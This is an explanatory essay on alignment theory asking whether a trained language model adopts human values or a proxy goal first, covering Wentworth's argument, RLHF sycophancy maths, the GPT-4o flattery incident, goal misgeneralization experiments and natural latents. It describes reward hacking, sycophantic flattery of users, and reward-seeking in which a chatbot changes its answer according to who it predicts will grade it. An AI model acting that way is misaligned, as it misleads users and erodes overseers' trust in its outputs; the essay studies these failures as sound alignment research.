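# Proxy goals or human values: which concept a trained AI system adopts first

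## The question and the two answers to it

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. In post-training, developers train it further on demonstrations, ratings or rewards, which shapes how it behaves. The model already has many concepts before post-training begins, because text about forests, tax law or family quarrels is easier to predict with some internal representation of those things. Post-training can therefore link the model's behaviour to a concept it learned in pretraining.

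Which concept a trained AI system adopts first is an open question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. The system could come to act on its concept of human values or on some concept of how its developers score it. The score never quite matches what people care about. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that human values have a modest but real chance of coming first. A commenter on his post gave reasons to expect the scoring measure instead.

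### A chatbot that learns from ratings

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that gives true and useful answers. It can't measure truth and usefulness directly, so it shows people pairs of answers and asks which is better. The raters usually pick the answer that is truer and more useful, but they also like to hear that they are right, so they sometimes pick the more flattering one.

The raters are the grader here, meaning whatever scores a model's output, whether a person, a set of tests or another language model. Their approval is a proxy, the measurable thing that training rewards in place of what people want from the system. Proxies are common outside AI too. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* mentions test scores as a stand-in for education and step counts for health. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy stops being a good guide once people make it their target. For example, a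 school that cares only about test scores will sooner or later teach to the test. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

People are too slow to judge every answer that a chatbot produces in training, so the company trains another model, the reward model, to imitate them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard recipe (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is the field's word for flattery and undue agreement). The reward model gives each answer a number r, and developers fit these numbers to the votes so that

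P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Post-training then raises the chatbot's average reward, while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. The idealised version of this problem has an exact solution, in which the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward.

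A hypothetical example shows how this can amplify a small bias. Suppose that when the user is mistaken, raters prefer flattery to correction in 60 of 100 comparisons, and that the chatbot flatters 30% of the time before post-training. A 60–40 split puts the reward for flattery about 0.41 above the reward for correction, so each unit of β multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5. The chatbot flatters 39% of the time at β = 1 and 76% of the time at β = 5, although the raters' preferences have not changed. Shapira and colleagues also find that the shift scales with p(1 − p), where p is the original share of flattering answers, so a model that almost never flatters to begin with hardly changes at moderate β.

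Human raters seem to favor flattery less than the usual account implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) scored how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of an open website vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and the answer should have agreed.

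A weak bias can still do harm. In the experiments of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about hypothetical scenarios 0.63 points higher in quality than other answers, from a baseline near 4.9. The sycophantic answers also left participants more certain they were right and less inclined to repair matters with the other person. At least one company has released a sycophantic model by accident. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI wrote that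 the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

The exponential formula gives only the share of flattering answers after training. Several quite different internal goals could produce the same share, and Wentworth's argument is about those goals.

### Wentworth's argument

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) starts by distinguishing between containing human values and being able to point to them. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere. But nobody could find those values among the molecules, let alone direct a machine to pursue them. That would require what Wentworth calls the embedding of values in the model, a specification of which part of the model corresponds to them. A model that predicts people well may still need a long specification.

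The same holds for trees, where the evidence is encouraging. A molecular simulation of a forest has no convenient component for "tree", but neural networks that learn by prediction often do. One neuron, one channel, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons responds when a tree is present. Wentworth explains this by proposing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, roughly a concept that many different learners arrive at because it summarises what matters for predictions about distant things. The position of each cell in a trunk doesn't affect anything on the far side of the field, so a model with limited capacity does well to drop such detail and keep the summary.

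Wentworth then argues that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way, and that humans have values much as trees have branching patterns. The values are part of the information that the concept bundles together. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values just from learning to predict. Most of his doubt was about whether the framework was right and how to treat properties of natural abstractions, as opposed to the abstractions themselves.

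A model that represents human values need not act on them. Whether it does depends, in Wentworth's argument, on the ratings. He grants that any data about what people want is only a proxy, and supposes that the data is very noisy. In the chatbot example, the raters get tired, misread answers and disagree with one another, so a slight excess of votes for flattery cannot be distinguished from the noise. The ratings then fit both the hypothesis that people vote for true and useful answers but make random mistakes and the hypothesis that they sometimes vote for flattery. Since the data cannot separate the two, the learner adopts whichever is easier. If pretraining has left it with a concept of human values, it can score well by using that concept straight away, whereas it would have to build a detailed model of the raters from the ratings themselves. Wentworth writes that the system uses its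 model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy".

A commenter on Wentworth's post offered the analogy of pointing to two power outlets in front of someone who does not speak your language. They will assume you mean power outlets rather than "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", though both concepts fit the examples equally well. Two examples are enough because the first concept is far more prominent than the second.

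For this to work with ratings, the data has to fall within what Wentworth calls a window. It must be good enough for the system to learn that human values predict the ratings, but too poor for it to learn exactly how people produced them. He adds that this window may not exist. An ordinary company will also tend to miss it in one of two ways. If the objective is crude, such as clicks or watch time, even a little data is enough to distinguish it from human values, and Wentworth expected most objectives in actual use to be of this sort. If the objective is better and there are a great many ratings, the noise averages out and the raters' bias becomes visible. In the comments, he said that the approach fails once the system converges on the true optimum of its training objective. Human values may be the best stand-in available while optimisation is weak or data is short. His claim is therefore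 about which concept the system adopts first, and it does not imply that this concept will continue to guide the system.

Trial and error could help people find a suitable objective, by training systems on several and keeping those that seem to do what they want. Wentworth's main worry is that this favours systems that look good to the people choosing, and nothing in the scheme detects deception. The proxy problem then recurs when people choose between systems.

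He put the chance of alignment by this path at 10–20% if human values have a simple embedding. Multiplying by the 70% chance of such an embedding gives 7–14%, and his overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He still found the path attractive because a system that acted on a basically correct model of human values could help design its successors without passing on an ever-growing error.

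Wentworth later added a qualification in the comments that affects any argument relying on the 70%, and said that nearly everyone he had talked to about the post had missed it. He was confident that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions: people care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields or random sets of atoms. He was much less confident that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, because they vary across cultures much more than the category "tree" does.

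### The reply: the proxy may be the more natural concept

The commenter who gives the other answer agrees that pretrained models will hold many natural abstractions, that training can use them, and that a concept of human values would be a quick route to good behaviour, with the "unnatural" proxy found only later, if at all. The commenter disagrees about which of the two concepts is the unnatural one.

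The commenter argues that human values are less of a single thing than trees or humans are. There are so many kinds of values that "human values are active" is hardly a sensible piece of information for a model to represent. The commenter concedes that trees come in kinds too, and means the point more as a sign of a difficulty than as a proof. A rating rule may be much more compact, so the proxy could often be the more natural abstraction. In those cases, the argument from ease of learning would support the proxy instead of human values, as was intended.

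The remaining hope is that proxies might be so specific to a particular training task that they never appear in pretraining. The model would then have to learn them from scratch, when it already had a concept of values. The commenter doubts this too, because people write at length about how they train AI systems, and those writings end up in the training text. To predict such text well, a model has to represent the proxies it describes. In the chatbot's case, the text could include an article about how current systems go wrong, explaining that the chatbot flatters its users because they click thumbs-up on flattery.

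Wentworth had already conceded a good part of this. Another commenter under his post objected that a very good predictor would have concepts for what people *say* about values, probably several for different groups, and that these would match ratings better than any concept of values themselves. Wentworth agreed, saying this was exactly why he expected alignment by default to fail most of the time and basically where his 10–20% estimate came from. He also thought that for most simple proxies, some natural abstraction is a closer match than human values. For example, if the proxy is what people call ethical on Twitter, a concept related to social signalling will probably fit better. The commenter on training text adds a reason to expect more of these rival concepts over time, since each published account of a training failure gives the next model more information about that failure.

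Both sides therefore agree that there is a proxy goal the system could adopt instead of human values. They disagree about how often the proxy is the more accessible concept, and the answer depends on what "the proxy" means.

### What "the proxy" can mean

In the chatbot example, "proxy" could refer to the exact proxy, meaning the full scoring rule of this particular training run. This is the reward model's score for every possible answer, including accidental quirks such as a slight preference for long replies or for a certain opening phrase. The pretrained model's training data cannot describe this rule, because the company creates it afterwards. General knowledge about raters is not enough to predict it either. On mistaken claims about moral and interpersonal matters, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a preference of 23.4 points for the more agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena, but a slight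 preference of 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. When the stakes for the user were higher, the gap roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. Even a model trained on every paper about sycophancy could not tell from them which sort of rater its own training would use. Wentworth's picture therefore holds up well for the exact proxy, because the model can learn it only from the rewards themselves, and that takes time.

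A known grader flaw is a kind of scoring error that public text describes. The obvious example is that raters prefer flattery, which has been written about widely, including in OpenAI's own explanations of the GPT-4o update. The commenter therefore has good reason to think a pretrained model can hold this concept. But the flaw would make a poor complete goal, because knowing that people overrate flattery doesn't help with a train timetable or a geometry proof, where most of the score still depends on being right. A model that picks up the flaw needs another goal as well, and the likely result is a chatbot that tries to be useful and also flatters. The measured preference for flattery is small and uneven, so in some datasets flattering everyone would earn little extra reward.

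The most serious rival to human values is the grader concept, the general idea "whatever the grader will mark as good". It is short, it applies to every question, and no rating can contradict it. Wentworth's window gives little protection against it, because the window works by keeping the model from learning the specifics of the rating process, and a model can adopt the grader concept without them. A model could begin with the guess that raters like true and useful answers, score as well as a model that acts on human values, and revise the guess as evidence comes in. Early in training, the two models might be impossible to tell apart from their answers. Wentworth's side can reply that the grader concept requires an extra inference at every step, about what someone else would think of the answer, and that a learner may settle on human values as the more direct route if both earn the same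 reward.

The differences show up when a user gives the chatbot a weak business plan. A chatbot that acts on human values points out the weaknesses. One that has those values plus the known flaw softens the criticism or praises the plan. If the chatbot acts on the grader concept, its answer depends on who it predicts will rate it. It praises the plan for a user with a thumbs-up button and lists the problems for a panel of accountants. A chatbot that has learned the exact proxy gives whatever answer the reward model scores highest, perhaps praise of a particular length and format.

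Flattery can also arise without such a concept. If warm opening lines have often been rewarded, the chatbot may produce them out of learned habit, without considering the grader. Researchers use the term reward-seeking only for a model that chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. A single compliment on a bad business plan is about equally consistent with a learned habit, a known flaw, the exact proxy and reward-seeking. Telling these explanations apart requires changing who is grading, or what the model believes about the grader, and checking whether the model still gives the compliment.

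## How training chooses between two concepts that fit the data

Besides human values and the proxy, countless odd rules fit any set of ratings because they happen to agree on the rated cases. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner settle on one of these rules over the others.

Which of two concepts a pretrained model adopts depends mainly on how easily it can represent each one using what it has already learned, and on how often the two give different answers on the training data. The concept that is easier to represent has an early advantage, which it should keep until enough examples have contradicted it.

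### Why pretraining reduces the number of labels

A long review under Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* restates his argument in terms of learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs. The reviewer imagines an AI that learns to predict a constant stream of observations and occasionally receives a label, such as a rating. If the rule behind the labels has a long description, the AI needs many labels to learn it from scratch. But the rule may have a short description in terms of the process that generates the observations. Then the AI can learn most of what it needs from the observations and use the labels only to pick out the rule. The reviewer was confident that this argument could be made rigorous, but did not give a proof.

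A textbook bound gives an idea of how large the saving could be. Suppose the labels contain no errors, and a learner finds a rule that fits all of them and takes L bits to describe, where each bit is one yes-or-no choice. To be 95% sure that the rule is wrong on fewer than 1% of new cases, it is enough to have

n = (L ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.01

labels. That comes to about 693,000 labels for a rule of 10,000 bits and about 7,200 for a rule of 100 bits. If pretraining supplies the parts from which a model can assemble the rule in 100 bits, it saves about 99% of the labels.

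This version of the argument holds even if only the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, which is all Wentworth says he is confident about. As the reviewer pointed out and Wentworth agreed, values only have to be simpler to express through the features a model learns in pretraining than through raw data. They could be a simple combination of concepts such as people, pain and promises, without a dedicated neuron.

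However, the same reasoning applies to any concept that is simple relative to the pretrained model. Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed to learn "raters like flattery" or "whatever the grader will mark as good", just as it does for human values. The reviewer also warned that natural abstractions cannot eliminate the need for labels. Someone still has to supply data and assume some relation between the data and what people value, and that assumption can be wrong.

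So the difference in complexity between the rival concepts matters more than the complexity of human values alone. Another commenter under the post suggested that naturalness is a matter of degree. People can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but it would be very far down the list of ideas that came to mind when they looked at something. We can measure a concept's place on such a list in bits if each extra bit of description halves the weight that a learner gives the concept before seeing any labels.

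### When the proxy overtakes human values

This example calculation uses invented numbers. A model chooses between human values and a proxy by updating its odds with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence. The proxy takes D more bits to describe, so the starting odds are 2^D to 1 in favour of human values. The two concepts imply opposite labels for a fraction d of the training examples. The actual labels follow the proxy, except for a fraction e that are wrong at random.

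Examples on which the concepts agree leave the odds unchanged. On the others, a label that matches the proxy is (1 − e)/e times as likely if the proxy is the true rule, which amounts to log2((1 − e)/e) bits of evidence for it. This happens with probability 1 − e. With probability e, the label matches human values and the same amount of evidence counts against the proxy. The average gain per disagreement is therefore (1 − 2e) log2((1 − e)/e) bits, and the proxy overtakes human values after about

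n = D / [d (1 − 2e) log2((1 − e)/e)]

examples. For instance, D = 30 gives human values a head start of about a billion to one. With 10% of labels wrong, each disagreement provides about 2.5 bits, so 12 disagreements cancel the head start. If the concepts disagree on 1% of examples, the model will have seen 12 disagreements after about 1,180 examples.

| Extra cost of the proxy, D | Share of examples with disagreement, d | Label error rate, e | Disagreements needed | Examples needed |
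|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1% | 10% | 12 | 1,180 |
| 30 bits | 0.1% | 10% | 12 | 11,800 |
| 30 bits | 1% | 40% | 256 | 25,600 |
| 5 bits | 1% | 10% | 2 | 200 |
| 5 bits | 1% | 40% | 43 | 4,270 |

If D is zero or negative, human values have no head start and the proxy leads from the beginning. Noise can't change this, because it only delays the point at which the proxy overtakes human values.

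Wentworth's window depends on e and d. He hopes that ratings are noisy enough, and conflicts between the ratings and human values rare enough, for training to end before the proxy overtakes. The commenter who expects the proxy to win is making a claim about D, that pretraining text describes proxies so often that a model needs few extra bits to represent them, or perhaps fewer bits than it needs for human values. Both claims could be true of the same training run, so showing that ratings are noisy would not refute the commenter.

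The window also has a lower edge, because the model needs enough labels to adopt human values at all rather than treat the ratings as random. Suppose it takes 100 bits to pick human values out of everything the model knows, and keep D at 30 and d at 1%. Human values would lead from about 200 to about 1,180 examples if 10% of labels were wrong, and from about 3,600 to about 25,600 if 40% were wrong. The added noise delays both edges by roughly the same factor. This gives a developer more room in absolute terms, but the proxy still overtakes at six or seven times the number of examples needed to learn human values. A larger D or a smaller d would increase that ratio much more.

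The different meanings of "proxy" correspond to different numbers in the formula. In the chatbot example, raters sided with flattery in 60 of 100 comparisons where the user was mistaken, so e is 40%. If such a conflict comes up once in 100 comparisons and the idea that raters like flattery takes 30 bits to add to human values, the model needs about 25,600 comparisons to learn it. If pretraining has already supplied the idea, so that adding it takes only 5 bits, 4,270 comparisons are enough.

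The exact proxy takes far more bits to specify. With 10,000 extra bits and the same d and e, it would need about 8.5 million comparisons to overtake. But a model doesn't have to learn the whole scoring rule at once. Each quirk takes a different number of bits to specify and conflicts with human values at a different rate. Suppose that a preference for long answers takes 10 bits, that the longer answer is worse in 20% of comparisons, and that raters choose it anyway in 55% of those. The model could learn this quirk from about 1,700 comparisons. Wentworth's picture therefore offers more protection against the exact proxy as a whole than against its simpler parts.

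For the grader concept, d can start near zero because that concept may at first lead to the same answers as human values. The ratings then hardly affect which concept the model adopts, and the simpler one stays ahead until the model has learned something specific about its graders.

With a reward model, the choice between concepts arises twice, first when the reward model is trained on people's ratings and again when the chatbot is trained on the reward model's scores. Noise in the ratings may keep the reward model from learning the raters' bias. But the reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, and the company can use it to score as many answers as it likes, so e is close to zero for the chatbot. If the reward model has already learned to score flattery highly, the noise in the original ratings no longer keeps the chatbot from learning to flatter.

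### Agents that learned a cheaper goal than the rewarded one

In experiments with simple video games, agents adopted an easily learned concept when d was zero. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. They trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, so they could not succeed by memorising a few routes, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

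The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they had learned to move right, so they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded.

They also gave a formal way to distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares how probable the agent's path is if the agent is pursuing some goal and if it is following an arbitrary fixed rule. On a small grid, a path that led reliably to the wrong square had a negative log probability of 14.1 assuming a goal and 30 assuming a fixed rule, so pursuit of a goal explained it much better. For an agent that wandered after starting from an unfamiliar square, the figures were 72 and 69, so a fixed rule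 explained its path slightly better.

When Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became far more likely to pursue the coin in the test, and more randomisation increased this further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere.

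Success rates in this game can be misleading because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent did not seek the coin out, and its higher rate could simply reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In CoinRun, the reward was exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent mistakenly learned an easier goal. Wentworth hopes that a system trained on flawed ratings will also learn an easier goal than the one being rewarded, but that people will benefit. CoinRun supports this mechanism but suggests that it is fragile, since conflicts between the two goals in 2% of levels had such a large effect. The rewards in CoinRun contained no noise, though, and noisy ratings would probably take longer to have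 that effect.

Other games in the same work show where the Bayesian calculation goes wrong. In one, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A Bayesian learner with error-free rewards would have dropped "go to the corner" after seeing cheese elsewhere. But neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the strengths of their connections in whatever direction improves the score, so a habit that still works most of the time can persist despite evidence that would make a Bayesian learner drop it. The formula may therefore predict that the proxy overtakes earlier than it actually does.

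A concept that gives a learner frequent feedback may also have an advantage, even if its description is no shorter. In one game, agents earned points only for opening chests, and they trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn partly because it happened more often than opening chests.

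A network can also use more than one concept at a time. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions near the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference across 950 images. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions its critic rated highest. A single training run had produced two different wrong goals, "move right" in the actor and "be at the wall" in the critic. A chatbot might likewise use its concept of human values for some questions and a concept of its graders for others, in which case it would be misleading to ask which one it had adopted.

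In reinforcement learning, d changes during training because the model's own behaviour determines which examples it sees. A chatbot that almost never flatters gives its grader few chances to reward flattery. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that such a chatbot hardly changes at moderate training strength. Once it starts to flatter more, conflicts become more frequent and evidence for the proxy accumulates faster.

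### How pretraining changes which concept is cheap

The game agents were trained from scratch, so which concepts were easy for them to learn depended on what a new network can easily extract from pixels. In one maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape. A language model being fine-tuned has already been pretrained, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretrained networks can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from networks trained from scratch.

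*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang et al., 2020) measured how these biases change with the amount of pretraining. Each of its 20 sentence-sorting tasks paired one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while every sentence in the second class had neither, so a model could sort them all correctly by using either feature. The test sentences had only one of the two features, such as an "-ing" main verb but no "the".

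Each model's score ranged from −1, if it consistently sorted by surface features, to 1, if it consistently sorted by grammar. Warstadt and colleagues tested 12 models that they had pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words, as well as the published version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model pretrained on about 30 billion words. They also ran control tasks with only one feature to check that a model could represent each feature.

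Models with little pretraining passed many of the grammatical controls, but they still sorted by surface features when they could use either kind. Only RoBERTa, which was pretrained on 30 billion words, favoured grammatical features with some regularity. In further runs, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences that supported the grammatical rule and contradicted the surface one. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to switch to the grammatical rule, and RoBERTa needed few or none.

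Wentworth estimates a 70% chance that models end up with a simple embedding of human values, but a model can represent a concept and still not use it when an easier one fits the training data. More pretraining did make models more likely to pass over surface features, which supports his view where the rivals to human values are surface quirks of the scoring rule. That result gives no similar reason to expect human values to beat the grader concept, which is also abstract and which a model would also learn from large amounts of text.

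### Measuring how cheap a concept is

So far D has been an invented number, but it can be roughly measured. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) developed a way to measure how much effort it takes to extract a concept from a model. The method counts the bits needed to send someone a list of labels when they already have the model's internal activity for each example. A small classifier, called a probe, trains on the labels sent so far and predicts the next batch. The better it predicts, the fewer bits the batch takes. A thousand yes-or-no labels would take 1,000 bits without any predictions, but might take only 250 if the probe learns quickly. The difference between the totals for two concepts is a rough counterpart of D.

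The measure helps predict what models do after further training. According to *MultiContrievers* (2024), Lovering, Jha, Linzen and Pavlick found in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pretrained Models* (2021) that language models judging whether sentences were grammatical relied on spurious features if those features were very easy to extract. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in training but isn't what the task is about. *MultiContrievers* also reports that the easier it was to extract gender from a language model, the more gender bias the model showed when it matched pronouns to people or sorted biographies by occupation.

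The same tendency appears when training uses rewards, which is closer to how companies train chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the method of Lovering and colleagues to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Across its tasks on toxic text, the description length of the spurious feature ranged from 0.29 times that of the intended feature (245 versus 829) to 3.42 times (851 versus 249). Neither kind of feature always had the shorter description, so general arguments about proxies or human values can't replace measuring the particular pair of concepts.

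A network can rely on a feature that is easy to pick up over one that predicts the labels better. Hermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, using artificial data in which they separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how available it is, meaning how readily a network picks it up. Their theory implies that the bias toward available features is inevitable in a simple nonlinear network with one hidden layer but absent from a linear one. Standard vision networks trained on natural images also relied on incidental features more than the statistics justified.

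If human values are the more available concept in a language model, the model might keep using them even though the proxy predicts the ratings slightly better, which would help Wentworth's case. If the grader concept is more available, the same bias hurts his case, and better ratings may correct it less than the formula implies.

The two halves of the calculation are probably not independent either. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which studies image classifiers and the mathematics of simple networks, found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label increased. In Wentworth's scenario, human values are the shortcut and the proxy determines the labels. If the two rarely conflict, evidence against human values might build up more slowly, and the system might also pick them up more easily in the first place.

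The same work found that its measure of availability could not detect one of two shortcuts in a set of bird photographs. The network learned that shortcut more slowly than the true label and the other one faster. A similar measurement taken early in a chatbot's training could show human values ahead and miss a grader concept that the chatbot would learn later.

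## Whether human values are a simple concept for a pretrained model

Human values get a bigger head start if a pretrained model needs fewer bits to pick them out. Wentworth expected it to need few bits, because he thought "human" was a natural abstraction and values were part of that concept. His later work with David Lorell defines natural abstractions precisely enough to check this step.

### The definition

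Suppose you roll a die 1,000 times and split the record into two halves of 500 rolls. You know only that the die is either fair or loaded to land on six 25% of the time. In 500 rolls, a fair die gives about 83 sixes, give or take 8, and the loaded one gives about 125, give or take 10. So you can identify the die from either half about 99% of the time, though ten rolls would not be enough. Once you know which die it is, the first half doesn't help you predict the second any further.

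Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn these two features into conditions. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of the die. Call the latent Λ and the two halves X1 and X2. The first condition, mediation, requires the halves to be independent given Λ:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ).

The second, redundancy, requires each half to determine Λ on its own, up to a small error ε:

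H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X2) ≤ ε.

Here H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing one half. If the two dice are equally likely at first, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, and seeing either half reduces it to less than 0.1 bits.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent, the precise version of a natural abstraction. The full record of 1,000 rolls satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because neither half contains the other. The fact that the die has six sides is redundant but fails mediation, because it doesn't specify the die's bias. A natural latent has to contain everything the parts share and nothing else. Wentworth and Lorell also give the example of a gas at equilibrium, where every sizeable chunk has the same temperature. Given that temperature, the molecules in one chunk carry no information about the molecules in another.

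The definition matters because of a theorem about translation between minds. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X1 and X2 but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is also redundant, it must be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. This is because Bob's latent accounts for everything X1 and X2 have in common, and Alice's latent is something they have in common.

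Conversely, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it is a natural latent. Bob could use X1 as his latent, because X1 trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent would then be a function of Bob's only if X1 alone determined it. The same argument applies to X2, so her latent must satisfy the redundancy condition. The results also hold approximately when the conditions do. If Alice is a person and Bob is a language model, the theorem suggests that the model's internal variables will contain her concept of a tree, provided the concept is a natural latent over things they both predict equally well.

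### What the theorem leaves open

Most of the published criticism concerns earlier versions of the theory. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separated the claim that many different minds learn similar concepts from the claim that redundant information describes those concepts, and they thought the theorems gave little support to the first.

One of their objections is now much weaker. It was that the early theorems described information that survives over infinite distances, while most useful concepts are more local. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. *Natural Latents: The Math* introduced a version that handles approximation, and the 2025 theorem applies to finite systems and still holds when there are small errors.

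A second objection is that the definition depends on how we divide the world into parts. Chan and colleagues imagine two particles whose positions are always both positive or both negative, so the sign of one can be inferred from the other. But a physicist could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which removes the redundant information. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which strongly favours dividing the world into neighbouring regions. One of the critics remained tentatively sceptical, since the centre of mass is also a reasonable thing to describe. The 2025 theorem assumes that the two agents can agree on some division, which seems harmless for dice and trees but is a problem for values.

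The most important objection here is that a model can contain information without storing it in a usable form. For example, cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but whose output is practically impossible to turn back into the input, even though it contains all the same information. Wentworth agreed that his results up to 2023 had ignored this problem. The 2025 theorem shows that Bob's latent contains enough information to determine Alice's, but not that the calculation is short. Wentworth's 2020 argument needs a concept that training can easily use. The theorem doesn't provide one, and neither would his molecular simulation of people.

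There was also no theorem in 2023 showing that training produces natural abstractions, so the claim has to be tested on actual networks. The evidence that Chan and colleagues review is mixed. Image networks often learn similar features and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But a 2014 comparison found features that appeared in only one of several networks, and in 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen found that different training runs of one language model generalised differently. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks learning a mathematical task acquired different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and data order. Wentworth and Lorell are more optimistic, citing the success of merging separately trained networks and a 2024 investigation by Huh and colleagues as signs that modern networks largely converge.

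Much of that convergence could come from shared training data. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that for any abstraction, one could probably build a system that fails to form it by giving the system different sensors. For example, a network that cannot detect colour would not form the concept "blue". This is a serious objection to the claim that all minds converge, but a weaker objection to the claim about pretrained language models, because they learn from human writing, which is full of information about what people want. Wentworth's argument could therefore work for them even if an AI trained only on radio signals from space would never form the same concepts.

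### From trees to values

To apply the definition to human values, we could treat the writings of different people as the parts. Redundancy then requires that any one person's collected writings reveal what human values are. They would reveal that people care about their children and dislike pain, but not how humanity in general weighs loyalty to family against fairness to strangers, because people disagree about that. Mediation also fails, because two people's writings share a language, news events and jokes even after we account for shared values.

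The parts could also be separate years of one person's life. A year of someone's conduct reveals a good deal about what they care about, and another year would reveal much the same. But memories, debts and illnesses also connect the years, so the natural latent would be something like the person's whole character and circumstances, with values as one component.

Wentworth made a similar argument in 2020, when he compared human values to the branching patterns of trees. But the mathematics Chan and colleagues reviewed does not separate the component from the rest. It defines all the redundant information together and doesn't show that this information divides into distinct concepts. For example, a gear has a rotational speed and a temperature, and the theorems do not rule out a mind that tracks only a weighted sum of the two. A language model might likewise represent a mixture of what a person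 values and what that person believes, fears or finds convenient. It could still predict the person well, but training could not easily use the values alone.

Wentworth later clarified that he is confident about the inputs to human values but much less confident about the values themselves, which fits this analysis. In another comment, he said that his 70% had been for the inputs being natural together with the general hypothesis, and that he would now give at least 85%. But *Alignment By Default* gave the 70% as the probability of a simple embedding of human values, and multiplied by it to get the 7–14% figure for alignment by this path. If the 70% was only about the inputs, he has given no separate estimate for a simple embedding of the values themselves, which the argument needs.

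A calculation with invented numbers shows how much of the saving from pretraining remains if the model has concepts only for the inputs to human values. Suppose a pretrained model has about a million concepts, so that identifying one takes 20 bits. If "human values" is one of them, training has to supply only those 20 bits. If the model has only the inputs, training has to supply 20 bits to identify each input and, say, 3 bits for its weight, which comes to 230 bits for ten inputs. By the textbook bound used earlier, the model needs about 1,700 labels in the first case and 16,200 in the second. Both are far below the 693,000 labels needed for a rule of 10,000 bits, so most of the saving remains even in the second case.

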